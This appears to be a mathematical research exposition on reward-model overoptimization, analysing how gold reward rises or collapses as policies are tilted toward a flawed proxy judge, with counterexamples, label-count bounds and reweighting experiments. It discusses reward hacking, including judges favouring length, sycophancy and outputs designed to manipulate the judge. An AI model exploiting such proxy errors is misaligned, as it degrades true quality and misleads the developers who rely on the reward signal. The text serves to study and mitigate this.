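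When a developer can label the unwanted behavior, M₁ and M₀ also determine the smallest penalty that keeps it from becoming more frequent than under π0. The penalty subtracts β log(M₁/M₀) from the reward of every output that has the behavior. Tilting π0 by this new reward gives the policy closest in KL to the original tilted policy among those that do not make the behavior more frequent. If M₁ is below M₀, no penalty is needed. In the example, the penalty at λ = 0.3 is 0.47 points. This is smaller than the gap of 0.75 between the average rewards because the rare high-scoring corrections already offset part of that gap.

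### How many times can gold reward turn?

Overoptimization usually means that gold reward rises and then falls as the proxy is optimized. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for tilted policies, best-of-n and some related methods, any bounded gold reward is either monotone in the strength of optimization or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is false as stated, though a weaker version holds. If the original version were true, a developer who saw gold reward rise and then start to fall would know that it would never recover.

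The proof relies on Samuel Karlin's theorem about sign changes. If a fixed function h(u) changes sign at most j times as u increases, then the mean of h(U) under the tilted policy changes sign at most j times as λ increases. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states the theorem in this form, for one bounded function h.

Khalaf and colleagues apply the theorem to the derivative of the gold curve, which for a tilted policy is

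G′(λ) = E_λ[ m(U)(U − K′(λ)) ].

Adding a constant to the gold reward doesn't change G′, so we can take m to be nonnegative. For a fixed λ, the function inside the brackets changes sign only once, where u equals the expected proxy reward K′(λ). The paper concludes from this that G′ changes sign at most once. But Karlin's theorem doesn't apply, because it compares the means of a single function under many policies, and here the function inside the brackets changes with λ as K′(λ) increases.

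Four proxy scores, 0, 1, 2 and 3, are enough for a counterexample. Let their reference probabilities be proportional to exp(−5u²) and their gold rewards be 0, 1, 0 and 1. Completing the square shows that the tilted probabilities are proportional to exp(−5(u − λ/10)²), so nearly all the probability is on score 1 at λ = 10, on score 2 at λ = 20 and on score 3 at λ = 30. Gold reward is about 0.007 at λ = 0, 0.987 at λ = 10, 0.013 at λ = 20 and 0.993 at λ = 30, so it rises, falls and rises again. It approaches 1 as λ grows, so someone who checked only that limit would miss the drop at λ = 20.

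These reference probabilities are extreme, since a score of 3 appears about three times in 10²⁰ outputs. Weights proportional to exp(−u²) give a milder version of the same pattern, with a score of 3 appearing about once in 11,000 outputs. Gold reward then rises from 0.27 at λ = 0 to 0.58 at λ = 2, falls to 0.42 at λ = 4 and rises to 0.73 at λ = 6.

The theorem also fails for best-of-n with uniformly distributed proxy scores, the setting Khalaf and colleagues study. Suppose gold reward is 1 for outputs between the 70th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The reference policy has a mean gold reward of 0.29. Best-of-30 raises it to 0.74, best-of-1,000 lowers it to 0.10, and best-of-100,000 raises it to nearly 1. A judge could produce this pattern if it gave most of its very high scores to padded notes and its very highest to excellent ones.

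To repair the result, we can apply Karlin's theorem to the gold curve itself. For any constant c,

G(λ) − c = E_λ(m(U) − c),

and m(u) − c does not depend on λ. So the gold curve crosses any horizontal line at most as many times as m does. If m rises to a single peak and then falls, it crosses each line at most twice, first upward and then downward. When the number of crossings is the same for both curves, their order is the same too, according to a lemma in *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011). A curve that crosses every horizontal line in this way cannot have a valley. *If m has a single peak, the gold curve therefore has at most one turning point, and that turning point is a maximum.* By the same argument, an m with a single valley gives at most one minimum, and an increasing m gives an increasing gold curve.

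In the counterexample, m rises, falls and rises again, crossing one half three times, and the gold curve also crosses one half three times. But the gold curve can have fewer crossings than m. If the four scores are equally likely under π0, the same gold rewards give G(λ) = e^λ/(1 + e^λ), which increases throughout and so crosses one half only once.

The family of policies must also satisfy a stronger condition than the one Khalaf and colleagues use. Karlin's theorem requires total positivity, a condition on the signs of determinants built from the policies' probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues assume order 2, which covers functions with one sign change and is enough for an increasing m. A single peak involves two sign changes and needs order 3, and *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (2025) connects the preservation of k peaks to order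 2k + 1. Tilting meets the stronger condition because the exponential weights exp(λu) are totally positive at every order, as *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019) notes in a study of interest rates. Best-of-n with continuous scores meets it too, since it is a tilt by the log of the rank.

Khalaf and colleagues also classify gold curves by the slope of m at the lowest and highest ranks. For example, if m rises at the bottom and falls at the top, they predict that gold reward will rise and then fall. But the slope at the bottom matters only if optimization starts from a policy that produces the worst outputs, which corresponds to λ = −∞. Developers start from π0, where the sign of the reference covariance determines whether gold reward first rises or falls. Suppose ranks are uniform and m rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth, then falls in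 a straight line to 0 at the top. The covariance is −0.07, so gold reward falls immediately instead of rising first.

If m has a single peak below the top score, then gold reward peaks at some positive λ exactly when the reference covariance is positive. It is harder to establish that m has a single peak, because m could rise again at scores too rare to appear in the sample. HedgeTune, an algorithm proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the derivative of gold reward from outputs with both proxy and gold scores, and searches for a point where the derivative is zero. If m is not single-peaked, that point could be a valley or the lower of two peaks in gold reward. Computing the entire gold reward curve from the same data would reveal this, at least over the range the data cover.

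### Distance from the gold-tilted policy

The gold curve ignores the cost of moving away from π0. A developer who values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake would judge a policy by the penalized gold objective,

J_V(π) = E_π(V) − β KL(π ‖ π0).

Let π_U be the policy tilted by the proxy and π_V the policy tilted by the gold reward, both with λ = 1/β. As shown in the first section, using the proxy gives a value of J_V that is β KL(π_U ‖ π_V) below the maximum.

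For the three notes at β = 1, the gold-tilted policy has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and an objective of 0.335. The objective is 0.200 for the reference policy and −0.075 for the proxy-tilted policy. Optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward therefore lowers the objective by 0.41, about three times the 0.135 that optimizing the gold reward gains over the reference policy. The loss comes from the third note, which the proxy-tilted policy produces 16 times as often as the gold-tilted one.

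By this measure the judge is worse than no optimization at every λ, including those at which gold reward goes up. At λ = 0.47, gold reward is 0.02 above its starting value, but the KL penalty is 0.10. For small λ, the change in the objective is approximately

λ(Cov(U, V) − σ²/2),

which is positive only if the slope of the best straight line for predicting gold from proxy reward is above one half. Here it is 0.24. Multiplying the judge's scores by 0.24 puts them on the scale of the gold reward, and at β = 1 the policy then ends up slightly better than π0. Rescaling only moves each point on the gold curve to a larger λ, but it matters for the penalized objective, which fixes how much gold reward a nat is worth.

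To see which errors matter, move gradually from one reward to the other. Let π_t be the policy tilted by (1 − t)U + tV, and let A(t) be the log of its normalizing constant. Then A′(t) is λ times the mean of V − U under π_t, and A″(t) is λ² times its variance. Writing out the KL from π_U to π_V gives A(1) − A(0) − A′(0), which is the remainder in a first-order Taylor expansion. In integral form, and multiplied by β, this is

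loss = λ ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(V − U) dt,

where Var_t is the variance under π_t. Both Dandapanthula and colleagues and *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* derive this formula. An error that is the same for every output costs nothing, since it adds no variance. Other errors count according to how much they vary under the policies between π_U and π_V, with more weight on those near π_U.

When λ is small, all these policies are close to π0, and the loss is about λ/2 times the variance of the error under π0. For the three notes at λ = 1, this approximation gives 0.21, half of the true loss. The error's variance is 0.43 under π0, 1.50 under the proxy-tilted policy and 0.12 under the gold-tilted policy.

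If U and V are jointly Gaussian under π0, the variance of the error is the same under every policy on the path, so the small-λ formula is exact at any λ. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* expresses the result as

KL(π_U ‖ π_V) = (1 − R²) KL(π0 ‖ π_V),

where R² = 1 − Var(V − U)/Var(V). Multiplying both sides by β turns the right-hand KL into the improvement in J_V that a perfect proxy would bring. An imperfect proxy therefore achieves a fraction R² of the possible improvement. This R² equals the squared correlation only if the proxy is on the right scale. A proxy equal to twice the gold reward is perfectly correlated with it but has an R² of zero, and the extra KL cancels the whole benefit. With three times the gold reward, R² is −3.

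In the Gaussian case, expected gold reward is linear in λ with slope Cov(U, V), so with any positive correlation it increases without bound as λ grows, even when R² is negative and the penalized objective gets worse.

Outside the Gaussian case, a developer who wants to repair the judge has to find its errors on outputs that the policies along the path would produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss by

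(λ/2) × C × Var_ρ(V − U),

where ρ is the distribution from which experts label outputs, and C is the largest factor by which any policy on the path makes an output more likely than ρ does. Labeling reference outputs can make the variance look small while C is enormous. They propose labeling outputs from an "envelope", which gives each output a probability proportional to the highest it could have under any reward close to the current judge.

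Suppose, in a simplified model, that 100 equally likely bad outputs make up 1% of the reference distribution and that each label corrects the judge only on the output labeled. After about 7,100 labels on reference outputs, at least 12 of the bad outputs remain unlabeled with 95% probability, and strong enough optimization will find them. With outputs drawn from the envelope instead, about 1,540 labels are enough to label all 100 with the same probability.

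Labeling outputs from the proxy-tilted policy would also work in that model, because the policy concentrates on outputs the judge overrates. This approach fails if the judge underrates good outputs, because the policy then gives them little probability and the labels don't reveal the mistake. The envelope keeps some probability on both overrated and underrated outputs.

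## Gold reward curves for particular proxy errors

Whether gold reward rises or falls depends on how the judge's errors relate to it. We can calculate the gold curve exactly under each of five simple assumptions about this relation, and the curves range from unlimited growth to sudden collapse.

### Independent error

Suppose the judge's score is the physician's verdict plus an error, U = V + X, and that V and X are independent under the reference policy. The mean of exp(λU) is then the mean of exp(λV) times the mean of exp(λX), and taking logs gives

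K_U(λ) = K_V(λ) + K_X(λ).

V and X stay independent under the tilted policy, and each is tilted by the same λ. Expected gold reward is therefore K_V′(λ), the same as a perfect proxy would give at that λ. The slope of this curve is the covariance of proxy and gold reward, which here equals the variance of V, K_V″(λ), so expected gold reward never falls as λ increases.

The cost of the errors appears in the KL instead, which also splits in two:

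KL = [λK_V′(λ) − K_V(λ)] + [λK_X′(λ) − K_X(λ)].

The first bracket is the part of the KL that raises gold reward. The second bracket only makes the errors larger, and multiplying it by β gives the loss in the penalized gold objective J_V.

Suppose 5% of the reference model's notes use bullet points. The judge adds two points for bullet points, but the physician's scores don't depend on them and follow a standard normal distribution.

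| λ | Gold reward | Notes with bullet points | KL that raises V | KL spent on bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 74% | 2.00 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 96% | 4.50 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 99% | 8.00 | 2.94 |

The KL wasted on the bullet-point error can't exceed 3.00 nats, which is the KL of always using bullet points. The KL wasted on a Gaussian error has no upper limit, and it is the same fraction of the total KL at every λ, equal to the error's share of the variance of U.

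Expected proxy reward exceeds expected gold reward by K_X′(λ), and this gap widens as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues compare the gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Independent error produces the same widening gap while gold reward keeps rising, so an eventual fall in gold reward needs some other cause, although Khalaf and colleagues attribute it to the winner's curse too.

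### Which tails Theorem 4 needs

Theorem 4 in Kwa and colleagues' paper is a strong version of this result. If V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's expected gold reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero. They say elsewhere that the theorem also requires V and X to be independent.

As printed, their proof assumes that half the expected gold reward is infinite in order to show that the whole is. The split of K gives a direct proof. Because K_V is convex and zero at λ = 0, K_V′(λ) is at least K_V(λ)/λ. For any number c, that in turn is at least

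c + log P(V > c)/λ,

where P(V > c) is the reference probability that gold reward exceeds c. This probability is positive for every c, so as λ grows, the bound approaches c. Gold reward therefore eventually passes any level.

The proof requires K_U(λ) to be finite at every positive λ. The paper's definition of light-tailed does not guarantee this, because it includes exponential tails. If X is exponential with mean θ, no best policy exists when β ≤ θ, so the limit in the theorem is undefined. The theorem needs errors whose tails are lighter than every exponential, such as Gaussian or bounded errors. The paper's Theorem 6, which covers filtering (keeping only outputs above a score threshold), does state a stricter condition of this kind, that the chance of the error exceeding t + 1 must become negligible relative to the chance of it exceeding t as t grows.

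### Exponential error

Exponential error is therefore a boundary case. Let V be Gaussian with standard deviation σ_V, and let X be independent of it and exponential with mean θ. For λ below 1/θ,

gold gain = λσ_V²

KL = λ²σ_V²/2 + x − 1 − log x, where x = 1/(1 − θλ).

As λ approaches 1/θ, the gold gain approaches σ_V²/θ and the KL goes to infinity. With σ_V = 1, θ = 0.5 and a mean gold reward of zero, the limit is 2:

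| λ | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.50 | 2.74 |
| 1.8 | 6.8 | 1.80 | 8.32 |
| 1.98 | 52.0 | 1.98 | 96.4 |

At most 2 nats of KL go toward raising V. At large KL, the remaining distance to the plateau is about σ_V²/(θ × KL), so halving it requires doubling the KL.

Keeping only outputs whose proxy reward is above a high threshold t gives the same plateau as tilting. An output with V = v passes the threshold with probability exp(−(t − v)/θ), which is proportional to exp(v/θ), so filtering tilts the distribution of V at λ = 1/θ.

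A real judge's errors have a maximum, so gold reward can start rising again. If we clip the error at 10 in the example, a best policy exists for every β. At λ = 2 the gold reward is 2 and the KL is 9.4 nats, and at λ = 3 the gold reward is 3 and the KL is 21.4 nats. With a perfect proxy, a gold reward of 3 would require a KL of only 4.5 nats.

If V also has an exponential tail, most of the increase in proxy reward comes from whichever of V and the error has the heavier tail. When V's tail has the larger mean, gold reward grows without limit as β falls toward that mean, while the average error stays bounded.

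### Independent errors with heavier tails

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post by two of the Kwa paper's authors, explains why exponential tails are the dividing line for filtering. Suppose the densities of V and X both fall off like exp(−x^c). When c is above 1, each further point of either quantity is harder to get than the last, so the most likely way to reach a high total is a moderate amount of both. When c is below 1, each further point is easier than the last, so a high total comes almost entirely from one of them, which is nearly always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

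Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this (Theorem 5). Under conditions slightly stronger than a heavy-tailed error and a lighter-tailed V, expected gold reward approaches its reference value as the filtering threshold rises. They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, giving V twice the standard deviation of X whenever X's was finite. Gold reward rose throughout when the errors were normal. In five of six settings with lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 draws.

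The result that independent error never lowers gold reward is specific to tilting by U, because exp(λU) splits into a factor for V and a factor for X. It does not carry over to best-of-n, which weights outputs by a power of their rank, because that weight does not split this way.

A heavy-tailed error must be clipped for tilting to have a best policy. The guarantee then holds, but gold reward may barely rise until the KL is large. For example, suppose the error X is the power-law scores from earlier, clipped at 1,000, and V is standard normal. At β = 40, the KL is 20.1 nats and gold reward has risen by only 0.025. Once nearly every output has the maximum error, further tilting raises the proxy reward almost entirely through V. At β = 0.5, the KL is 22.7 nats and gold reward is 2. A plot of gold reward against KL would look flat for 20 nats and then rise steeply.

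### Jointly Gaussian rewards

If U and V are jointly Gaussian under π0, m(u) is a straight line, and the formula that the last section gave for the first few nats is exact at every KL:

gold gain = λ Cov(U, V) = ρσ_V√(2KL).

A fraction ρ² of the KL comes from changing the distribution of V. The error may now be correlated with V, but the gold reward curve still can't change direction, because gold reward is linear in λ.

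Independent Gaussian error is a special case, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use as their simplest model of a noisy proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In this model, m(u) rises by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) for each point of proxy reward, so, as they note, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so they conclude that the noise violates these assumptions or that another kind of error is present.

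Unlimited growth at a fixed correlation is also implausible for a proxy learned from finite data. Aouad and colleagues study a model in which every response has an independent Gaussian gold reward and the developer learns about these rewards from M pairwise comparisons. A fraction p of all responses are possible answers to any given prompt. They prove that every policy satisfies

gold gain ≤ σ_V√(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

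The KL part is the same sub-Gaussian bound as before. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM could answer the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is the mean. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws.

With pM = 300, the cap on gold gain is 3.58σ_V. A jointly Gaussian proxy with ρ = 0.7 would exceed this cap beyond 13.1 nats, so the gold reward curve must stop following the square root by then. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. The paper also constructs comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound.

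The assumption that different responses have independent rewards is severe, because it prevents a reward model from generalizing between similar responses. The fraction p is a crude substitute for that generalization. The bound also doesn't determine whether the gold curve levels off or falls.

### A Gaussian proxy with a curved gold mean

Suppose the proxy scores are Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, but outputs with very high scores are worse than outputs with moderately high ones. The simplest such relation is

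m(u) = au − bu², with a and b positive.

Under the tilted policy, U has mean λσ² and its variance is still σ². The mean of U² is therefore λ²σ⁴ + σ², and the change in gold reward is

aσ²λ − bσ⁴λ².

Now let d be √KL, so that λσ = √2 d. The change becomes

√2 aσd − 2bσ²d².

This has the form d(c₁ − c₂d), with c₁ = √2 aσ and c₂ = 2bσ², which Gao and colleagues found to fit their best-of-n results. Gold reward peaks at λ = a/(2bσ²), where the KL is a²/(8b²σ²) and the gain is a²/(4b). It returns to its starting value at four times that KL. With σ = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 3.1 nats and falls to zero at 12.5 nats.

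Best-of-n follows the same formula only approximately. When proxy scores are Gaussian, best-of-1,000 gives a mean proxy reward of 3.24 and a standard deviation of 0.35, while the tilted policy with the same KL (5.9 nats) has a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example, gold reward increases by 1.32 with best-of-1,000 and by 1.07 with tilting.

Gao and colleagues suggest that c₁ reflects how much of the optimization goes into selecting for noise, while c₂ mostly reflects failures of the reward model on outputs unlike its training data. They give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In the quadratic model, c₁ is exactly √2 ρσ_V, because aσ equals ρσ_V, so a developer can check it against the correlation in a sample of reference outputs. A similar check for c₂ requires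 gold scores for outputs with high proxy scores.

### Reading m from a measured curve

For any m, not only a quadratic one, tilting a Gaussian proxy gives

G(λ) = the mean of m(λσ² + σz), where z is standard normal.

If we plot gold reward against expected proxy reward instead of KL, the curve is m smoothed by a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If m is quadratic, smoothing lowers it by the constant bσ² without changing its shape, so the gold curve peaks at the same proxy reward as m. We can then calculate a and b from c₁ and c₂.

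In general, though, blurring destroys detail. Suppose σ = 1 and the judge is perfect up to a score of 5, but every output that scores higher has a gold reward of −5. The function m then drops vertically from 5 to −5. The gold curve instead peaks smoothly at 2.84 when the expected proxy reward is 3.3, returns to near zero at 5, and approaches −5 only above 7. Someone who saw only this curve might think the judge's accuracy declines gradually.

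Ripples in m are flattened even more. A wave that repeats every 4σ keeps 29% of its height in the gold curve, and one that repeats every 2σ keeps 0.7%. Recovering the shorter wave would require multiplying the measured curve, including its noise, by about 140. A smooth gold curve is therefore weak evidence that m is smooth.

The blurring also limits what a developer can learn about higher scores from a measured curve. Nearly all of the tilted policy's scores are within 2σ of their mean, so a curve measured up to an expected proxy reward of 3σ contains almost no information about m above 5σ. It does contain some information about m between 3σ and 5σ, which is above the average output's score. In the example, the drop at 5 has visibly lowered gold reward by the time expected proxy reward reaches 3.3.

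All this assumes that the scores are Gaussian far into the tail, which a sample can't confirm.

### Rare overrated outputs

The last section introduced the two-type model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, in which good outputs score 0 on both rewards and bad ones have a gold reward of −1. Let γ be the bad outputs' proxy reward and ε their total reference probability. Their share under the tilted policy follows the pass/fail formula, with p = ε and λγ in place of λ, so it reaches one half at

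λ = (1/γ) log((1 − ε)/ε),

which we can call the switch point. For γ = 1, the switch point is 4.6 if 1% of reference outputs are bad and 13.8 if one in a million is. Making bad outputs ten times rarer delays the switch by only 2.3/γ. The share always rises from 10% to 90% over an interval of 4.4/γ, however rare the bad outputs are. The rarer they are, the longer optimization appears safe, and the more abrupt the change looks by comparison.

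Gold reward only falls in this model, so a mixture is more realistic. Suppose the judge scores ordinary outputs perfectly, so U = V, and their rewards follow a standard normal distribution. One output in a million instead has a gold reward of −5 and a normally distributed proxy reward with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.

Tilting multiplies the total weight of the ordinary outputs by exp(λ²/2) and that of the rare ones by exp(4λ + λ²/2). The odds of a rare output are therefore about e^(4λ) to a million.

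| λ | Rare outputs | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 2.6 | 3.2% | 2.73 | 2.36 | 3.68 |
| 3 | 14% | 3.56 | 1.88 | 6.03 |
| 3.45 | 50% | 5.45 | −0.77 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 7.60 | −4.09 | 20.1 |

At λ = 2 the policy is almost indistinguishable from one tilted by an error-free proxy. Gold reward peaks at 2.36 when λ is about 2.6, and by λ = 4 it is far below its value at λ = 0. If the rare outputs were a thousand times rarer, the λ at which the policy switches to them would rise only from 3.45 to 5.2.

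The same collapse looks much more gradual when plotted against KL. Gold reward peaks at 3.7 nats, returns to zero at 10.5 and reaches −4.1 at 20.1. The fall is spread out because making a one-in-a-million output common takes up to 13.8 nats by itself. A developer who sweeps β will therefore probably see an abrupt change, while one who tracks gold reward as KL rises during training may see a steady decline.

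The proxy error is hard to detect in reference samples. About 32 ordinary outputs and 0.5 rare ones per million score above 4, so even the top-scoring reference outputs are nearly all good. The error does show in the proxy reward, which would be 3 at λ = 3 and 4 at λ = 4 if scores were Gaussian, but is actually 3.56 and 7.60. The difference is harder to see when the proxy reward is plotted against KL. At 6.03 nats, the Gaussian formula predicts 3.47, which is only 0.09 too low.

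### How many labels it takes to find them

The last section gave label counts for a version of the two-type model with 100 equally likely bad outputs, where each label corrects the judge only on the output labeled. In general, if k of N bad outputs remain unlabeled, the switch point is about

λ = (1/γ) log((1 − ε)N/(kε)).

With γ = 1, ε = 1% and N = 100, labeling 88 of the 100 bad outputs only moves the switch point from 4.6 to 6.7, and the developer has to label all 100 to remove it.

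Collecting every item in a set by random draws is slow because the last few items take a long time to appear. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this to show that labeling outputs drawn from the reference distribution leaves some bad outputs uncorrected until the number of labels is of order (N/ε) log N. If the outputs are drawn from their envelope distribution instead, order N log N labels are enough, and they prove that no other way of choosing outputs at random improves on that order. Envelope sampling therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/ε, which is largest when bad outputs are hardest to find.

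Assuming that a label corrects only one output makes the problem harder than it usually is, because an expert who sees one invented diagnosis can tell the judge to penalize all of them. The envelope also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which may make the problem easier than it is, and the paper acknowledges that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

### What makes gold reward fall

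| Relation between proxy and gold | Gold gain at λ | Behavior as optimization grows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error, K finite everywhere | K_V′(λ) − K_V′(0) | rises toward the best possible gold reward |
| Independent exponential error, Gaussian V | λσ_V², for λ < 1/θ | levels off at σ_V²/θ |
| Jointly Gaussian | λρσσ_V | grows as √KL if ρ is positive |
| Gaussian proxy, m(u) = au − bu² | aσ²λ − bσ⁴λ² | smooth peak, then a fall |
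| Rare overrated outputs | follows a perfect proxy until near the switch point | collapses to the rare outputs' gold reward |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. It proves that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. For tilted policies, the tail of an independent error determines how much KL goes into raising the error instead of gold reward, and so whether gold reward grows or stalls. Gold reward falls only if the error depends on it, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. This can happen without a tail, as in the two-type model, where the discrepancy takes only two values.

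A measured curve can help distinguish the last two models. In the quadratic model, the gain at the peak is exactly half the value on a straight line in √KL with the same initial slope. In the mixture with rare outputs, it is 87% of that value. A curve that follows the line closely and then falls abruptly below it suggests a separate class of overrated outputs, although a sharp drop in m at a high score would look similar.

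### Is the error independent?

The optimistic results assume that the proxy's error is independent of gold reward, which would not hold even for a very good reward model. Suppose a reward model is calibrated, so that outputs it scores u have an average gold reward of u. Then Cov(U, V) equals Var(U), and the covariance of the error U − V with V is Var(U) − Var(V). This is negative unless the model is perfect, because a calibrated model underrates the best outputs and overrates the worst. Independence is not necessary for a good outcome, however, since m(u) = u in this case and gold reward rises exactly as fast as proxy reward.

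The dependence is less benign in actual reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites many studies in which reward models favored longer responses regardless of content. A length bonus would still be an independent error, like the bullet points above, if length were unrelated to quality. But in research the paper describes, two ways of removing the preference more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators did prefer the longer response. The paper also argues that correcting for length can redirect optimization toward sycophancy or expressed confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models still favor agreement with the user, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. Agreeing with a false belief makes an answer worse, so an error that rewards it is not independent of V.

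More data would not necessarily remove bias from the learned reward. Shapira and colleagues analyze the reward that best fits the whole population's preferences, leaving aside sampling noise and the limits of the model, so any systematic bias that remains comes from the feedback itself.

In the theory of Kwa and colleagues, light tails and independence together should rule out overoptimization. The open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, but they also mention that the reward models in those experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors. A commenter on the forum post also objects to assuming independence, arguing that a human judge's ratings may be reliable for ordinary proposals but fail completely for a proposal designed to manipulate the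 judge, so the errors would not resemble random noise.

Errors that average zero at every level of gold reward do not guarantee that gold reward grows without limit, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, gold reward V is standard normal, and the judge's error has mean zero and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1. For all other outputs the judge is exactly right. High scores then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of gold reward under ever stricter filtering at 0, but it is actually 1, because even among the mediocre outputs a higher V makes a very high score more likely, by a factor that grows with the threshold. The counterexample still holds, since gold reward would grow without limit if every output had the same noisy error. Tilting gives the same limit of 1. At λ = 2, expected gold reward is 0.49,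 compared with 2.0 when the error is equally noisy for all outputs, so making the judge more accurate on the best outputs removes three quarters of the gain.

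## Experiments that reweight scored responses

A developer can measure which of these curves a real reward model produces without training anything. The tilted policy is the reference policy with its responses reweighted, so reweighting a large batch of scored reference responses approximates it at any λ.

### The design

For one prompt, sample S responses from π0 and score each with both the proxy and the gold reward. Then give response i the weight

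w_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j).

Weighted averages of the two scores estimate expected proxy and gold reward under the tilted policy. The KL estimate is

Σ w_i log(S w_i),

which is the divergence of these weights from equal weights. Changing λ changes only the weights, so one pool of responses gives the whole curve. Researchers repeat the calculation for many prompts at the same λ and average the results. The same pool also gives a best-of-n curve, if each response's weight is the probability that it has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n.

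The tilting formulas hold within the pool by arithmetic, whatever the data. Reweighting experiments can test assumptions about the rewards, such as normal scores, independent errors or a conditional gold mean with a single peak, but not whether training would reach the tilted policy.

### How far a pool reaches

The KL estimate can't exceed log S, its value when one response has all the weight. For S = 8,192 this limit is 9.01 nats, but precision runs out much sooner. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision. It is roughly S/C, where

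C = (mean of exp(2λU)) / (mean of exp(λU))² = exp(K(2λ) − 2K(λ)).

When S responses sampled from π0 are reweighted to the tilted policy, the effective sample size is S divided by one plus the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from π0. For Gaussian scores with variance σ² and tilt λ, this divisor is exp(σ²λ²). The exponent is twice the KL divergence, so the effective sample size is S exp(−2 KL).

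Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the same ratio to bound a second kind of error. Imagine drawing a fresh pool of S responses and returning one of them at random with the weights above. The KL from the tilted policy to this "pool policy" is at most log(1 + (C − 1)/S). For Gaussian scores and S = 8,192:

| KL of tilted policy (nats) | Its mean score, in σ above the reference mean | Effective sample size | Bound on KL from tilted to pool policy |
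|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1,109 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 150 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4.5 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 3.46 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

At 4.5 nats, half of the tilted policy's outputs score more than 3σ above the reference mean, but a pool of 8,192 has only about 11 such responses. The weights in an actual pool will usually be more even than the table suggests, because C depends mostly on scores around 6σ, which the pool doesn't contain. An effective sample size computed from the pool's own weights can therefore be misleadingly high.

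Other score distributions have different limits. With uniform scores, about 300 effective responses remain at a KL of 3 nats. With exponential scores, C is already infinite at 0.31 nats. More generally, reweighting needs a pool of at least about exp(KL) responses to work, according to a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* describes.

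Averaging over prompts reduces the noise but not the bias. With 128 prompts, an effective sample size of 20 per prompt becomes about 2,600 in total. But if λσ = 5, the tilted policy's mean score is 5σ above the reference mean. The best response in a Gaussian pool averages only about 3.8σ above it, so reweighting underestimates the mean score for every prompt.

This matters most for the rare overrated outputs described in the previous section. If they occur once in a million responses, an experiment with 128 pools of 8,192 responses would contain about one, affecting only one prompt's curve. The measured gold reward would then keep rising where the true gold reward collapses.

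### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

The pool policy is also a practical way to generate text. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(λU). It approaches the tilted policy as n grows, and ordinary best-of-n as λ grows with n fixed. A "tilting" curve from 8,192 reweighted responses, averaged over pools, is exactly the gold reward of soft best-of-8,192.

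*Universal Bounds* proves that soft best-of-n is never further from π0 in KL than the tilted policy at the same λ. It also shows that the pool's KL estimate exceeds the tilted policy's KL by less than log 2 (0.69 nats) on average, so any larger average error must be an underestimate. A numerical search in the paper suggests that the largest possible average excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a sampler with a single setting, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more response than that number, and keeps the best. When proxy scores are uniform on [0, 1], the selected score x has density

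(1 + μx) exp(μ(x − 1)).

The exponential factor is the tilt at λ = μ, and the factor 1 + μx varies slowly by comparison. Khalaf and colleagues say the extra KL, compared with a tilted policy of equal expected reward, is at most 0.007 nats, but their formula gives a maximum of about 0.0007.

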